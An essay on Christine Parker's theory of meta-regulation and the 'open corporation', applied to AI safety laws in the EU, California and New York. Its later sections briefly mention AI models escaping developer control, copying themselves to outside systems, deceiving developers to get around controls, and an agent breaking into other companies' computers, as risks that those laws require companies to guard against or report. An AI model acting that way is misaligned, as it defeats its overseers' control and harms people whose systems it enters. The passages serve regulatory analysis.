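# Christine Parker's Meta-Regulation and The Open Corporation, Applied to AI Companies

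## Parker's account of how companies regulate themselves

Christine Parker is an Australian legal scholar who studies how companies respond to the law. She earned her doctorate at the Australian National University and has held a post there. Melbourne Law School's profile *Professor Christine Parker* lists her as a professor of law and a chief investigator in an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

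In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Parker asked when companies can succeed at self-regulation, meaning their own rules, staff and procedures for meeting their legal and social responsibilities. She concluded that they cannot do it alone. The law has to supervise how they regulate themselves, which she called meta-regulation. Regulators and the people a company affects must also be able to influence and contest its internal decisions. A company that met this standard would be an "open corporation". The theory is relevant to AI because companies that develop the most capable models now write their own safety policies, and lawmakers have to decide how far to rely on them.

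Parker addressed what she later described as a paradox: the law sets companies up to make a profit, but regulation is meant to make them serve public goals that may reduce that profit, at least in the short term. In *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, Parker (2021) pointed out that the word "regulation" suggests an authority that forces firms to obey by threatening them, while "compliance" suggests firms that others can trust. Threats alone achieve little, because a firm complies only if it organises itself to do so. For example, its staff have to keep the payroll honest and waste out of the river even when no inspector is there. Colin Scott, another scholar of regulation, reads Parker's approach as based on the idea that companies, rather than the regulator, have most of the capacity to achieve what the regulator wants. In the book's *Conclusion* (2002), Parker argued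 that because managers ultimately decide whether a company complies, policymakers have no choice but to find out when self-regulation works.

Profit is one obstacle to self-regulation, and the organisation itself can be another. According to Spender (2002), in a book review for an Australian law journal, Parker accepted that companies are full of people with consciences, but also that an organisation can have a morality of its own that deflects or overpowers theirs. For example, an employee who would never cheat a neighbour may process a misleading contract because that is how the office works.

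### Responsive regulation and its pyramid

Parker built on responsive regulation, a theory that the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book. The book included a revised version of a 1982 article by Braithwaite on "enforced self-regulation", so it already contained the idea that the state might use companies' own rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a long quarrel between people who thought that only tough sanctions move companies and people who put their faith in persuasion. Their starting point, in Parker's summary, was that motives are mixed. A firm may obey because it fears a fine, because it wants the respect of others or because its managers think the rule is right, and it may have all of these motives at once, pulling in different directions. A regulator that only punishes will sour the goodwill, and one that only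 persuades will lose to the firms that are playing for time. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore arranged the regulator's options as a pyramid. From the base upwards, Parker's version has six levels:

1. Advice, persuasion and education.
2. Negotiation and settlement, in which regulator and company agree on what the company will put right.
3. Notices, warning letters and administrative penalties.
4. Civil penalties.
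5. Criminal prosecution.
6. Removal of the company's licence, which ends its right to do business. Parker calls this corporate capital punishment.

The regulator starts at the base and presumes the company will cooperate. It moves up reluctantly, one step at a time, when dialogue fails, and comes down when the company shows it is willing to repair the harm and reform itself. The regulator should even be able to forgive a history of wrongdoing.

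Ayres and Braithwaite gave two reasons why this order should work better than a fixed policy. First, a manager who cares only about money will see that cooperating early is cheaper than facing the harsher penalties higher up the pyramid, and once that manager is cooperating, appeals to duty or reputation may start to have an influence. Second, companies are more likely to accept a harsh penalty as fair if the regulator tried respectful methods first, so the penalty does less damage to whatever moral commitment they had.

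Parker looked at regulation from the company's side and asked what a large firm must be like inside for the regulator's persuasion to have any effect. The regulator's advice has no effect if nobody at the company has the job of hearing it or the standing to act on it.

### What the terms mean

A chemical plant that stores a toxic solvent is regulating itself if its managers write storage rules, train the staff and inspect the tanks, whether or not a law requires it. Under management-based regulation, the law requires the plant to analyse its own hazards and follow a plan for managing them, but does not prescribe a type of tank or a maximum number of leaks. Under meta-regulation in Parker's sense, the law also requires the plant to evaluate whether its system works and report the findings, and a regulator checks those findings against the law's purpose, such as safe workers and clean water.

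Other writers use the word more narrowly. *What is meta-regulation?*, a web introduction to a book on the subject, gives probably the best-known meaning, in which a business develops its own rules and submits them to a regulator for approval. Parker complained in 2021 that this usage reduces the idea to a relationship between one regulator and one firm, in which the regulator merely "risk-manages" the firm's risk management. It leaves out the workers at the plant and the people who live downstream, who were central to Parker's idea.

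### Three phases

In the book's second chapter, *The potential for self-regulation*, Parker (2002) set out three phases that a company's management must pass through: a commitment to respond, the acquisition of specialised skills and knowledge, and the institutionalisation of purpose. She offered the open corporation as an ideal and the phases as a hypothesis about how companies might reach it. Each phase is a decision point at which outsiders can change what the company does. If they apply pressure only at the start, they cannot be sure that anything suitable will follow.

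The compliance managers Parker interviewed were clear that commitment has to come from the very top, from the chief executive and sometimes the board. Parker (2002), in *Cultivating self-regulation leadership*, reported that this commitment is "rarely, if ever, spontaneous". It is usually prompted by a regulatory disaster or a public relations crisis, either at the company itself or at a parent company, an associated firm or a near competitor. Some managements respond by deciding to become known as leaders in good conduct, and Parker found the most robust commitment among these. Others follow later, when compliance systems have become a normal part of doing business. But the commitment can easily stall. According to Parker (2002), in *Self-regulation methodology and social harmony*, the typical early response is a general statement of policy that gives managers no specific steps, no standards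 and no incentive to carry it out.

Parker's theory of responsibility begins with a disaster, which is uncomfortable. Parker (2002) softened this a little in *Motivating top-management commitment to self-regulation*, writing that a potential crisis of publicity or litigation can also capture managers' attention, but then someone outside the company has to make the threat believable.

A company that has never regulated itself rarely has anyone who can act on the new promise, so in the next phase it acquires the skills, generally by setting up a compliance department or similar. Outside pressure is less visible in this phase. Leading firms build model systems, sometimes with regulators or public interest groups, and other firms copy them. The danger is that the company treats the new department as the solution. Parker observed that compliance staff often hope to harmonise business with society's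 values, and she thought this hope was often naive. They work where profit and responsibility conflict, and under pressure from the business side they can challenge the company's power structure, give in, or give up the role.

Institutionalisation means that responsibility becomes part of how the company makes its ordinary decisions. A company stalls at this stage when it adds a compliance system without changing its management habits or culture. Regulators and other outsiders push it forward by demanding an account of how its self-regulation is working, which prompts the company to criticise itself and start the cycle again. The law contributes what Parker called the triple loop, a duty on companies to evaluate and report on their self-regulation so that regulators can judge whether the law's aims are met.

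### Why insiders matter so much

In every phase Parker relied on people inside the company whose job is to look after its responsibilities, such as environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance officers. She called their existence a linchpin. A regulator or campaign group can demand a change, but only insiders can attend the meeting where a product manager decides whether to make it, and they can tell the meeting what people outside are complaining about.

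These insiders have divided loyalties. Parker (2002), in *Model Corporate Citizens*, took the dilemma from Andrew Newton, an experienced compliance manager in British financial services. A compliance officer must be close enough to the business to find lawful ways for it to get what it wants, and independent enough to say when there is no lawful way. Parker saw two different jobs in this description, a harmonising one and a political one, and favoured the political one. She thought compliance staff should use conflict to make managers argue about what the company is doing and to bring outsiders' views into the argument, rather than absorb it so that everyone else can get on with business. She also warned that both governments and top managers tend to leave all the work of reconciling business with responsibility to compliance departments.

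That is a lot to ask of employees whom the company can dismiss. This helps explain why Parker also wanted people outside the company to be able to influence it.

### Permeability and the right to contest

Permeability is the degree to which outside values and complaints reach a company and change its decisions. Parker (2002), in *The three strategies of 'permeability' in the open Corporation*, described three ways a company can increase it. First, the company can work from the bottom up by drawing on employees' own values. Second, it can report on its self-regulation to stakeholders, consult them and let the people it affects challenge its decisions. Third, it can build procedures into its everyday management to ensure that it notices problems of responsibility, learns from them and responds.

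Parker said that none of this makes the company a democracy. As Spender explains, she thought it a mistake to copy the institutions of representative government, and turned instead to a test from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, a decision is legitimate if people can contest it after it is made, in forums and through procedures that all concerned find acceptable. The test suits a company fairly well because managers can go on managing and nobody has to settle in advance which values the company should serve. Parker expressly did not assume that there are community values on which everyone agrees, and she limited the responsibilities in her study to those that regulation already imposes. Contesting a decision afterwards is a poor remedy for irreversible harm, which is presumably one reason the strategy also includes consultation.

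Parker wanted the right to contest to have some force, so an advisory panel that managers are free to ignore would not meet her standard. She proposed that companies above a certain size should have to adopt "access to justice plans" that give real rights to people with legitimate complaints. In a 2007 chapter, summarised in Professional Standards Councils' *Meta-regulation*, she argued that meta-regulation requires adequate recognition of the rights of customers, employees, local communities and others, both to a fair procedure and to the substance of what they are owed. For that reason, she added, it may have little to do with most of what businesses and governments call corporate social responsibility.

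### The evidence, and the amoral calculator

*The Open Corporation* draws on fieldwork in Europe, the United States and Australia, according to its abstract, and on a large body of other people's studies. Spender says Parker's own fieldwork covered environmental obligations and equal employment opportunity. Parker interviewed compliance professionals and closely studied early participants in the Greenhouse Challenge, a voluntary Australian programme for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

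Most of the cases show companies behaving well. Spender found the exceptions in the sixth chapter, on the "pathologies" of self-regulation, most interesting. There Parker examined misconduct at Monsanto, the agricultural company, and Shell, the oil company, and traced it to particular failures in how each regulated itself. A separate account of Monsanto, in Samuelson and Birchard's *The Voice of the Stakeholder* (2003), gives some idea of what it is like to deal with an impermeable company. Monsanto hired the British consultant John Elkington in 1996 to help its executives understand sustainability. By 1998 Elkington had ended the relationship, and he later called the company "constitutionally deaf".

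Sceptics explain such cases by saying that companies are amoral calculators. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a firm $1 million, the fine is $5 million and the chance of being caught is one in ten. The expected fine is $500,000, so the firm breaks the rule. If all companies reason like this, a compliance department is at best a cheap way to lower the expected fine, and talk of openness is irrelevant.

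Parker replied that the picture is too simple, and reported that more varied motives are found both by compliance managers and in empirical research on deterrence. As Spender describes Parker's answer, companies want to be seen as legitimate, respond to shame and bad publicity, and can sometimes be persuaded without a direct threat. Some influential people inside them care about responsibility for its own sake, and in some firms compliance has become such a habit that doing anything else is almost unthinkable.

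This answers part of the objection. Even a manager who only calculates profit has reason to avoid shame, since losing customers costs money, and Parker wrote that managers often take responsibility into account because they think it strategic. Her sources were also likely to see the better side of companies, because compliance managers have a professional interest in the subject and firms that join a voluntary programme early are not typical. The evidence counts against the view that companies respond only to fines, but it does not show how many would behave responsibly if nobody were watching. Her theory does not depend on that number being large, because the pyramid gives calculating managers a reason to cooperate, and the commitment phase usually starts with a crisis rather than a change of heart.

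### The restaurant chain

Much then depends on who can put pressure on a company, and regulators often can't apply enough. In an example Parker gave in 2021, a celebrity chef runs a chain of restaurants and doesn't bother with accounting systems that would ensure fair pay for all staff. The workplace regulator may have too little influence to change the chef's priorities and too few inspectors to check every restaurant's books.

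Employees and their union know about the underpayment because it is happening to them. They can blow the whistle, then ask banks, institutional investors, the media and customers to withdraw their support until the chef puts proper systems in place across the whole chain. Each of these groups can put pressure on the chef in ways the regulator can't. A bank can make credit harder to get, and diners can eat somewhere else. Parker expected the effect to spread through the industry, well beyond what inspections could achieve, as other owners saw what had happened and paying staff properly became normal.

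The example is hypothetical, and it goes well because everyone does their part. If the staff are afraid to speak, or the diners do not much care, the chef faces only the understaffed regulator. Parker's theory, like that of Ayres and Braithwaite, assumed strong governments, a strong civil society and companies capable of doing the right thing, with the loss of a licence as the final threat. She acknowledged in the same chapter that these conditions are often missing where scholars and regulators apply the theories.

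## How the law would supervise self-regulation, and how well this has worked

A company that has gone through Parker's three phases has trained staff, procedures and perhaps good intentions, but outsiders still can't tell whether its system protects anyone. In her chapter on meta-regulation in *The Open Corporation*, Parker blamed both managers and the law for this. Organisations are good at spreading responsibility until nobody holds it, and Parker thought the law had very few techniques for dealing with that, so she proposed the triple loop.

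### The triple loop

In the first loop, the company runs its procedures and corrects problems as they come up. In the second, it evaluates those procedures and reports what it found. In the third, the regulator uses the report to judge whether the law is achieving its real aims, such as safe workplaces, equal opportunity or a cleaner environment. Many companies would stop at the first loop without a legal duty to go further.

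Parker used her example of a restaurant chain to make a point about pressure from unions and customers, but it can also illustrate the loops. Suppose the celebrity chef has given in, and the chain now has a payroll system for its ten restaurants. A cook complains that Sunday's overtime is missing, and the payroll manager checks the roster and pays it. This is the first loop, and a well-meaning company could repeat it for years, paying whoever complains.

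After several such complaints, the company asks why they keep coming. It checks 100 payslips against the rosters and finds that 15 show too little pay, all of them from restaurants where the software stops counting hours at midnight. It replaces the software and pays the staff what they are owed. Then it tells the workplace regulator what it checked, what it found and what it changed, which completes the second loop.

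The regulator now has to decide whether the chain's staff are receiving their lawful pay. It can compare the report with what the union has heard and visit a restaurant or two. If the wages are now right, it can leave the chain alone. Otherwise, it can demand a better system or start to climb the enforcement pyramid. It may also find that other chains use the same software, which no single complaint would have revealed.

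How much the regulator learns depends on what goes into the report. The chain could truthfully write that every manager had completed payroll training and that the board had approved a fair-pay policy, and the regulator would still not know what the cook was paid. The chain also chooses which payslips to sample, so the regulator needs another source of information, most obviously the staff.

### Disclosure, complaints and protected self-criticism

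Parker proposed several legal tools to support the loops. One would require a company to disclose to the people it affects how it manages its responsibilities and how well it performs. Spender explains that shareholders who care about a company's conduct can act on that concern only if they have reliable information, and that their informed investment decisions should make the market work better. Spender found the idea compelling but was a little sceptical at first, because Australia's rules for listed companies had not yet secured even the basic corporate governance information that other countries required.

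Publicity can also make up for weak penalties. In another example from 2021, Parker imagined a regulator that can't fine a large, profitable firm enough to deter it from fixing prices. The regulator can make sure the media name the firm, and then expect industry peers, rating agencies and consumer groups to punish it in their own ways.

Parker's "access to justice plans" were meant for people the company has already harmed, who need more than information. At the restaurant chain, a plan might let the cook take a complaint to someone other than the manager who writes the roster, and set a deadline for an answer. The plan would have to meet benchmarks set by the general law. Courts could review it, but Parker wanted judges only to point out where the company had failed and send the matter back for the company to work out its own solution.

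Parker also wanted to protect companies that investigate their own conduct honestly, because doing so creates evidence that their opponents can use in court. She proposed an immunity modelled on legal professional privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. It would protect the results of a company's self-evaluation from disclosure in litigation, as part of a policy to encourage companies to reveal and correct their own breaches.

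Spender called both the limit on the courts and the immunity "a little dangerous". Parker's test of legitimacy was whether people can contest a company's decisions. Spender thought these proposals would undermine their ability to do so, because courts would no longer deliberate on people's substantive rights and companies would hold information that no judge could examine.

How much the limit on the courts matters depends on what other rights the complainant has. An underpaid cook already has a claim under ordinary wage law, and if that claim survives, the plan only gives the cook a cheaper way to pursue it. A neighbour kept awake by the restaurant's late deliveries may have no clear legal right at all. If the company hears the neighbour politely, follows its procedure and changes nothing, a court that reviews only procedure has to accept the result. Courts have sensible reasons for restraint,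 since judges know little about running a payroll and a company may take more care over a solution it designed itself. In 2007 Parker insisted on substantive as well as procedural rights, which partly answers Spender's point but leaves open who would enforce the substantive ones.

The immunity is harder to defend. If it covers the check that found 15 low payslips, a cook who sues for back pay can't use that check to show that the company knew about the problem, and colleagues may never learn that they have a claim. Yet without any immunity, the chain's lawyers might advise against checking. The immunity also conflicts with Parker's demand for disclosure, which is meant to give affected people reliable information about results. A narrower immunity would ease the conflict. It could protect only the company's analysis of what went wrong. The court could then still see the payslips and rosters,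 and the regulator could see everything, so the third loop would still work.

### Who decides what a company owes

Other critics doubt the whole approach because it gives companies a say in what the law means. Parker's chapter does give them this say, since it lets companies work out how to put their regulatory responsibilities into practice and choose which values to follow where society has not reached enough agreement. For example, a duty to pay staff fairly clearly requires at least the legal minimum wage, but it may be unclear whether a trial shift counts as work. The chain will settle that question in its own policy, and it has a financial reason to decide that a trial shift is not work.

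Steve Tombs and David Whyte raised a similar worry about responsive regulation in a 2013 article on UK health and safety enforcement. In Parker's summary, they argued that when regulators negotiate compliance with firms, both sides tend to treat a real conflict between business and the public interest as apolitical. For example, an argument about how fast a production line can safely run might become a discussion of whether the firm has updated its risk assessment.

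Parker also points to research on how some people's understanding of compliance comes to seem more legitimate than others', including Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), a book on American civil rights law. A central worry in this research is symbolic compliance, meaning policies and offices that look like compliance but do little to change what a company does. A firm might write an anti-discrimination policy, appoint an officer to run it and go on promoting the same kind of people as before. If judges and regulators then accept the policy as proof that the firm obeys the law, the firm has in effect helped to decide what the law requires. The triple loop can be abused in the same way, because a company can produce an evaluation for show as easily as a policy.

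Parker's 2007 chapter on legal accountability for corporate social responsibility considers the objection that meta-regulatory law will focus on a company's internal processes. The company could then avoid facing conflicts between its interests and social values, and avoid being held accountable for how it resolves them. According to the summary by Professional Standards Councils, Parker replied that a law with this fault does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation. To meet them, the law has to make companies follow a process aimed at responsible outcomes, and it has to recognise the rights of the people affected.

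This reply is partly a matter of definition. If a law that fails in this way never counts as meta-regulation, no such failure can be evidence against the theory. The reply is more useful as a test of particular laws. A law passes if someone compares the company's process with what happens to the people it should protect, and if those people can object. Parker claimed only that one could imagine laws that pass this test, and see partial examples of them.

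Parker's test is much narrower than Scott's use of the term "meta-regulation" in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?*, which covers regulation of self-regulation in general. Scott considers the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices very much meta-regulatory, but it hardly qualifies on Parker's criteria. Under the directive, a trader that claims to follow a code of practice can face sanctions for breaking the code's firm commitments. But the directive sets no minimum for what a code must contain. A trader with a demanding code therefore takes on more legal risk than a trader with a vague one, and nobody has to check whether either code protects customers.

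### How the idea shrank in practice

Parker complained that meta-regulation had shrunk, in regulators' practice as well as in scholarship, to a regulator approving one firm's risk plans. She blamed this partly on narrow ideas of what the rule of law requires and partly on a wish not to interfere "too much" in markets. She also complained that regulation had often become a way to make further commercial expansion look legitimate without attaching enough responsibility to it.

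The public's absence matters because regulators and companies can get comfortable with each other. Ayres and Braithwaite had devoted a chapter to "tripartism", their proposal that public interest groups should join the negotiations between a regulator and a firm and hold both to account. Under tripartism, the union in the restaurant case would see the chain's evaluation and could point out that the sample left out the two restaurants with the most complaints. A regulator who meets only the chain's compliance manager may never hear about those restaurants.

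Regulators also often lack the power to take away a licence, the final threat in Parker's theory, and this weakens them. If a regulator can do no more than ask for a better plan, a company that wants to delay can submit poor plans indefinitely.

Parker has since questioned whether openness to stakeholders would be enough, even with a responsive regulator. In *Reconstituting the Contemporary Corporation through Ecologically Responsive Regulation*, Parker and Haines (2023) examined responsive regulation combined with companies that answer to many stakeholders, which is close to what *The Open Corporation* recommended. They accepted that this combination widens companies' sense of responsibility, but pointed out that in practice it has not prevented serious ecological destruction, and argued that it pays too little attention to the social and natural systems on which all business depends. They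 now favour legal reforms that would encourage companies to make solving problems their main purpose, along with regulation that supports the businesses that do most good. This is a considerable change from *The Open Corporation*, which took the profit-making company as given and tried to make it more open to stakeholders.

### What the evidence tests

Most of the measurable evidence comes from management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), used case studies of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to show that it can be effective. But it covers only part of what Parker proposed, because a legislature can require a company to plan without giving employees or neighbours any right to contest the plan.

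In the 1990s, 14 American states did roughly this for toxic chemicals. They adopted laws that required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used several years of data on just over 31,000 plants across the United States to compare changes at plants subject to these laws with changes at other plants. Plants subject to the laws cut their total pounds of toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it created less waste.

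This is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what a plant does, which counts against the view that plans are always symbolic. But total pounds are a rough measure of harm, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. The figures also come from the plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national disclosure scheme. Because the scheme covered plants in states with and without planning laws, Bennear's comparison shows roughly what planning adds when companies already have to disclose their results, but not what it would achieve without that disclosure.

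Across more than 7,100 plants studied over 16 years, average releases per plant fell by 11.5 to 12.4 per cent after states adopted pollution-prevention programmes. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* treats such programmes as voluntary or "quasi-regulatory", because they may require a plant to file reports but do not require it to pollute less. Some states also offered free technical advice or public awards, so planning may not account for the whole reduction.

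Food safety provides a second case. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted its *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* rule (2001) after several hazards involving fruit and vegetable juice. Under HACCP, a producer works out where contamination could enter or survive, chooses the steps at which it can control the danger, and monitors those steps.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, studied the rule's effect using national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which here meant subtracting the change in illnesses in a comparison group from the change in illnesses from juice. They estimated that the rule reduced illnesses by 462 to 508 a year, and judged that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

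Illness is a better measure than paperwork, and it is the sort of result Parker wanted regulators to look at. But the juice rule required more than planning. When the FDA issued it, an official of the National Food Processors Association told Just Food that processors would have to cut the most resistant pathogens in their finished juice 100,000-fold, and stressed the importance of pasteurisation. A company that pasteurised its juice to meet that target would have made it safer even if its hazard plan was poor. Minor and Parrett's estimate therefore covers the combined effect of the planning duty and the pathogen target.

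Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), cite both the pollution and the juice results in support of management-based regulation for AI, but add that good results are never guaranteed. Research on compliance systems in other fields has similarly found that firms with certain kinds of system have fewer violations, but the effects are modest and also depend on managers' attitudes and the organisation's culture. This fits Parker's warning about companies that set up a compliance department and change nothing else.

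The planning studies leave out people outside the company, whom Parker considered very important. The surveys of Australian businesses that she conducted with Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen come closer to covering them. In articles published between 2008 and 2012, the two examined firms' mixed motives for complying, tested responsive regulation in enforcement, and asked how far third parties influence compliance. Parker drew on this work in 2021 to argue that neighbours, activists, investors and customers can all press a firm to comply. If enough influential groups expect compliance, she argued, the firm comes to see it as right for its own sake and stops calculating whether to comply.

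This research bears on permeability more directly than the pollution or juice studies do, but surveys have their own weaknesses. Businesses may make their motives sound better than they are. Firms that already take the law seriously may also notice their critics more, so outside pressure could correlate with good compliance even if it had little effect.

None of these studies tests Parker's whole model. To do that, researchers would have to compare companies that only have to plan with companies that must evaluate themselves and report the results, that give affected people enforceable rights, and that could lose their licences. Scott has called for comparisons between well-defined meta-regulatory regimes across industries and countries, partly to find out where direct government control would work better.

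## AI laws that require companies to manage their own risks

Laws in Europe, California and New York now require companies to write down how they will manage the risks of their AI systems, but let the companies decide much of what the plans say. None of these laws refers to Parker, so applying her theory to them is an interpretation. It helps to separate laws that only make companies plan from laws that let a regulator find out whether the plans work.

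### The case against fixed rules

Coglianese and Crum, who work in law and computer science, argue for compulsory planning because AI is so varied. AI software looks for skin cancer, recommends films and steers cars, and each use can go wrong in its own way. A car may hit someone, while a hiring tool may favour men because it learned from records of mostly male applicants. General-purpose models add to the variety because their users decide what to do with them. The technology also changes fast, so a rule that suits current models may soon be out of date.

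They conclude that regulators can't rely mainly on fixed rules. To prescribe a design, a regulator has to know in advance which designs are safe. For example, a model banned from using race as a variable can still discriminate by postcode, and the ban might stop its developers from checking for this. Prescribing results is often no easier, because harmful outputs can be too numerous to list, hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

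Companies know more about their own systems than regulators do. Coglianese and Crum therefore want the law to make each company state what its system is for, look for ways it could fail, test it, act on the findings, and repeat the process. They would keep some fixed rules. An AI braking system can be given the same test as any other brakes, and a law could require a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

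Their last premise is that companies won't plan well if nobody checks. Some will "go through the motions", so regulators or other outsiders have to audit the plans.

### Whether regulators can check the plans

This last premise is in tension with the others, because a regulator that knows too little to write the rules and can't monitor the outputs may also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

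These laws depend on a company's plan being easier to check than to write, which is sometimes the case. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was, and the car's human supervisor was allegedly watching television. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer could have noticed that gap without knowing how to build the car.

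Other flaws are harder to spot. Suppose a company reports that it asked its model to help plan a cyberattack and the model gave no useful help. To find out whether the testers tried hard enough, the regulator may have to repeat the test on a version of the model without safeguards, which takes access, time and people with rare skills. Food inspectors could measure the pathogens in finished juice, but there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. The company may know more than the regulator and still not know enough to judge that risk.

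The regulator can check how companies manage their risks only if the law gives it its own access to the models and it has enough skilled staff to use that access. The fact that companies know more than the regulator doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Who else could do the checking

In *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, Hemphill and Longstreet (2023) explicitly propose meta-regulation for AI, but they use two definitions from other scholars, both much broader than Parker's. Peter Grabosky applies the term to regulatory activity by the state, business and public interest groups. Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson apply it to deliberate attempts by outside regulators to get firms to develop their own responses to public problems.

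Hemphill and Longstreet want the US Congress to endorse a set of AI principles, expand a federal advisory committee and give industry standard-setters a formal role. They prefer guidance to new binding rules, with existing consumer and civil rights law as a backstop. They think consumers need clear information on how well firms follow good practice, but their proposals for Congress would not require a company to evaluate its own system and report the results to a regulator. Their own example of meta-regulation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is stricter, since it can audit and punish American stockbroking firms.

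*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives more attention to the problem of checking. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical ability to regulate AI in detail, but that leaving the standards to industry puts choices about values in private hands. They propose that governments set the required outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Governments would also license private regulators, and each company would have to buy the services of one. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that regularly samples the decisions of a bank's AI. The government would audit the private regulators against the outcomes it had set.

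Under Hadfield and Clark's model, checking could attract money and talent that public agencies struggle to get. But companies would choose and pay their own regulators, so competition could reward lenient regulators unless the government audits them well. The government can do that for outcomes that happen often, such as fraudulent transactions, but it would be much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, because strict and lax regulators would have the same clean record until the first one. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every case. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system might regulate.

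Parker contributed to Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, an Australian research centre's response to a government consultation. The submission had more than two dozen contributors and notes that they may not all agree with every point, so it is weak evidence of Parker's own views. Still, much of it is close to her theory. It gives "qualified support" to rules that make firms identify and reduce risks, provided that firms face consequences when they fail. The submission argues that enforcing the duty to manage risk is not enough. Other laws must also forbid the harmful act itself, and someone must be able to enforce them.

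Weatherall and colleagues also note that the firm best placed to assess a risk may have reasons to underestimate it. To counter this, they suggest putting a system in a default risk category unless the firm proves that it belongs in a lower one. They also want people affected by AI to help decide on precautions, and unions and advocacy groups to have easier access to enforcement. An example from welfare shows why this matters. An official might class a wrongly stopped benefit as a reversible harm because the agency can restore it, but the claimant may have become homeless in the meantime.

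### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, take measures against them and watch for new ones once the system is on the market. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written policies on matters such as design, testing, data and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

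Companies do not have to follow either article yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start date for high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

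The delay does not cover general-purpose models. Since August 2025 the developers of the most advanced ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

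The Code sets some minimum standards. For example, a company's security has to protect its models against non-state outside attackers, insiders, and a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. The company should hire independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 working days with a model before release.

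California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model, or begun to, with at least 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models and work with outsiders. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen call it quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

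| | What the company must write | Who evaluates it | Who may read it | Maximum penalty | Can affected people contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Risk-management records and quality-management policies | Usually the company, sometimes an outside assessor; national authorities can check | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Partly: they can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions |
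| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models, under the Code | A safety framework and a report on each model | The company, usually independent evaluators, and the EU's AI Office | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No specific right; companies that build on a model can complain |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, reports on new models and summaries of risks from internal use | The company; the law does not require an outside evaluator | The public, with some redactions; only the state sees the internal-use summaries | $1 million per violation | No, but the public can report incidents |
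| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A more detailed safety framework | Mainly the company | The public, with some redactions | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as announced at signing | No |

The EU and California differ more in their penalties than in the documents they require. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million in the EU. In California it could be fined $1 million per violation, which a manager who thinks only about money could treat as a minor cost.

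SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a company breaks the law if it breaks a promise in its own framework. The EU directive that Scott discussed has the same weakness. SB 53 does at least specify the topics a framework must cover, and because frameworks are published, researchers and journalists can compare companies' promises.

California and the EU both try to protect the insiders Parker relied on. Under SB 53, large developers must give staff who manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and monthly updates on how the company is responding. Developers may not punish these employees for taking certain serious concerns to the state's attorney general. The EU's Code has similar promises against retaliation, and its Commitment 8 says that risk staff should be independent.

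### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before releasing it, or never release it. An unreleased model can still do harm, for example if someone steals it or it gets onto the internet during a test.

The AI Act deals poorly with this because its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its duties are clearest for models that customers can already use, although a model may be least predictable while its developer is still testing it.

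SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state therefore learns what each company has concluded about its unreleased models, but it does not get access to the models, and the public does not see the summaries.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are also narrower than they sound. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would not clearly fit either category. The EU's Code has a wider list, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies must report those within five days and follow up with a root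 cause analysis.

### The EU's first enforcement test

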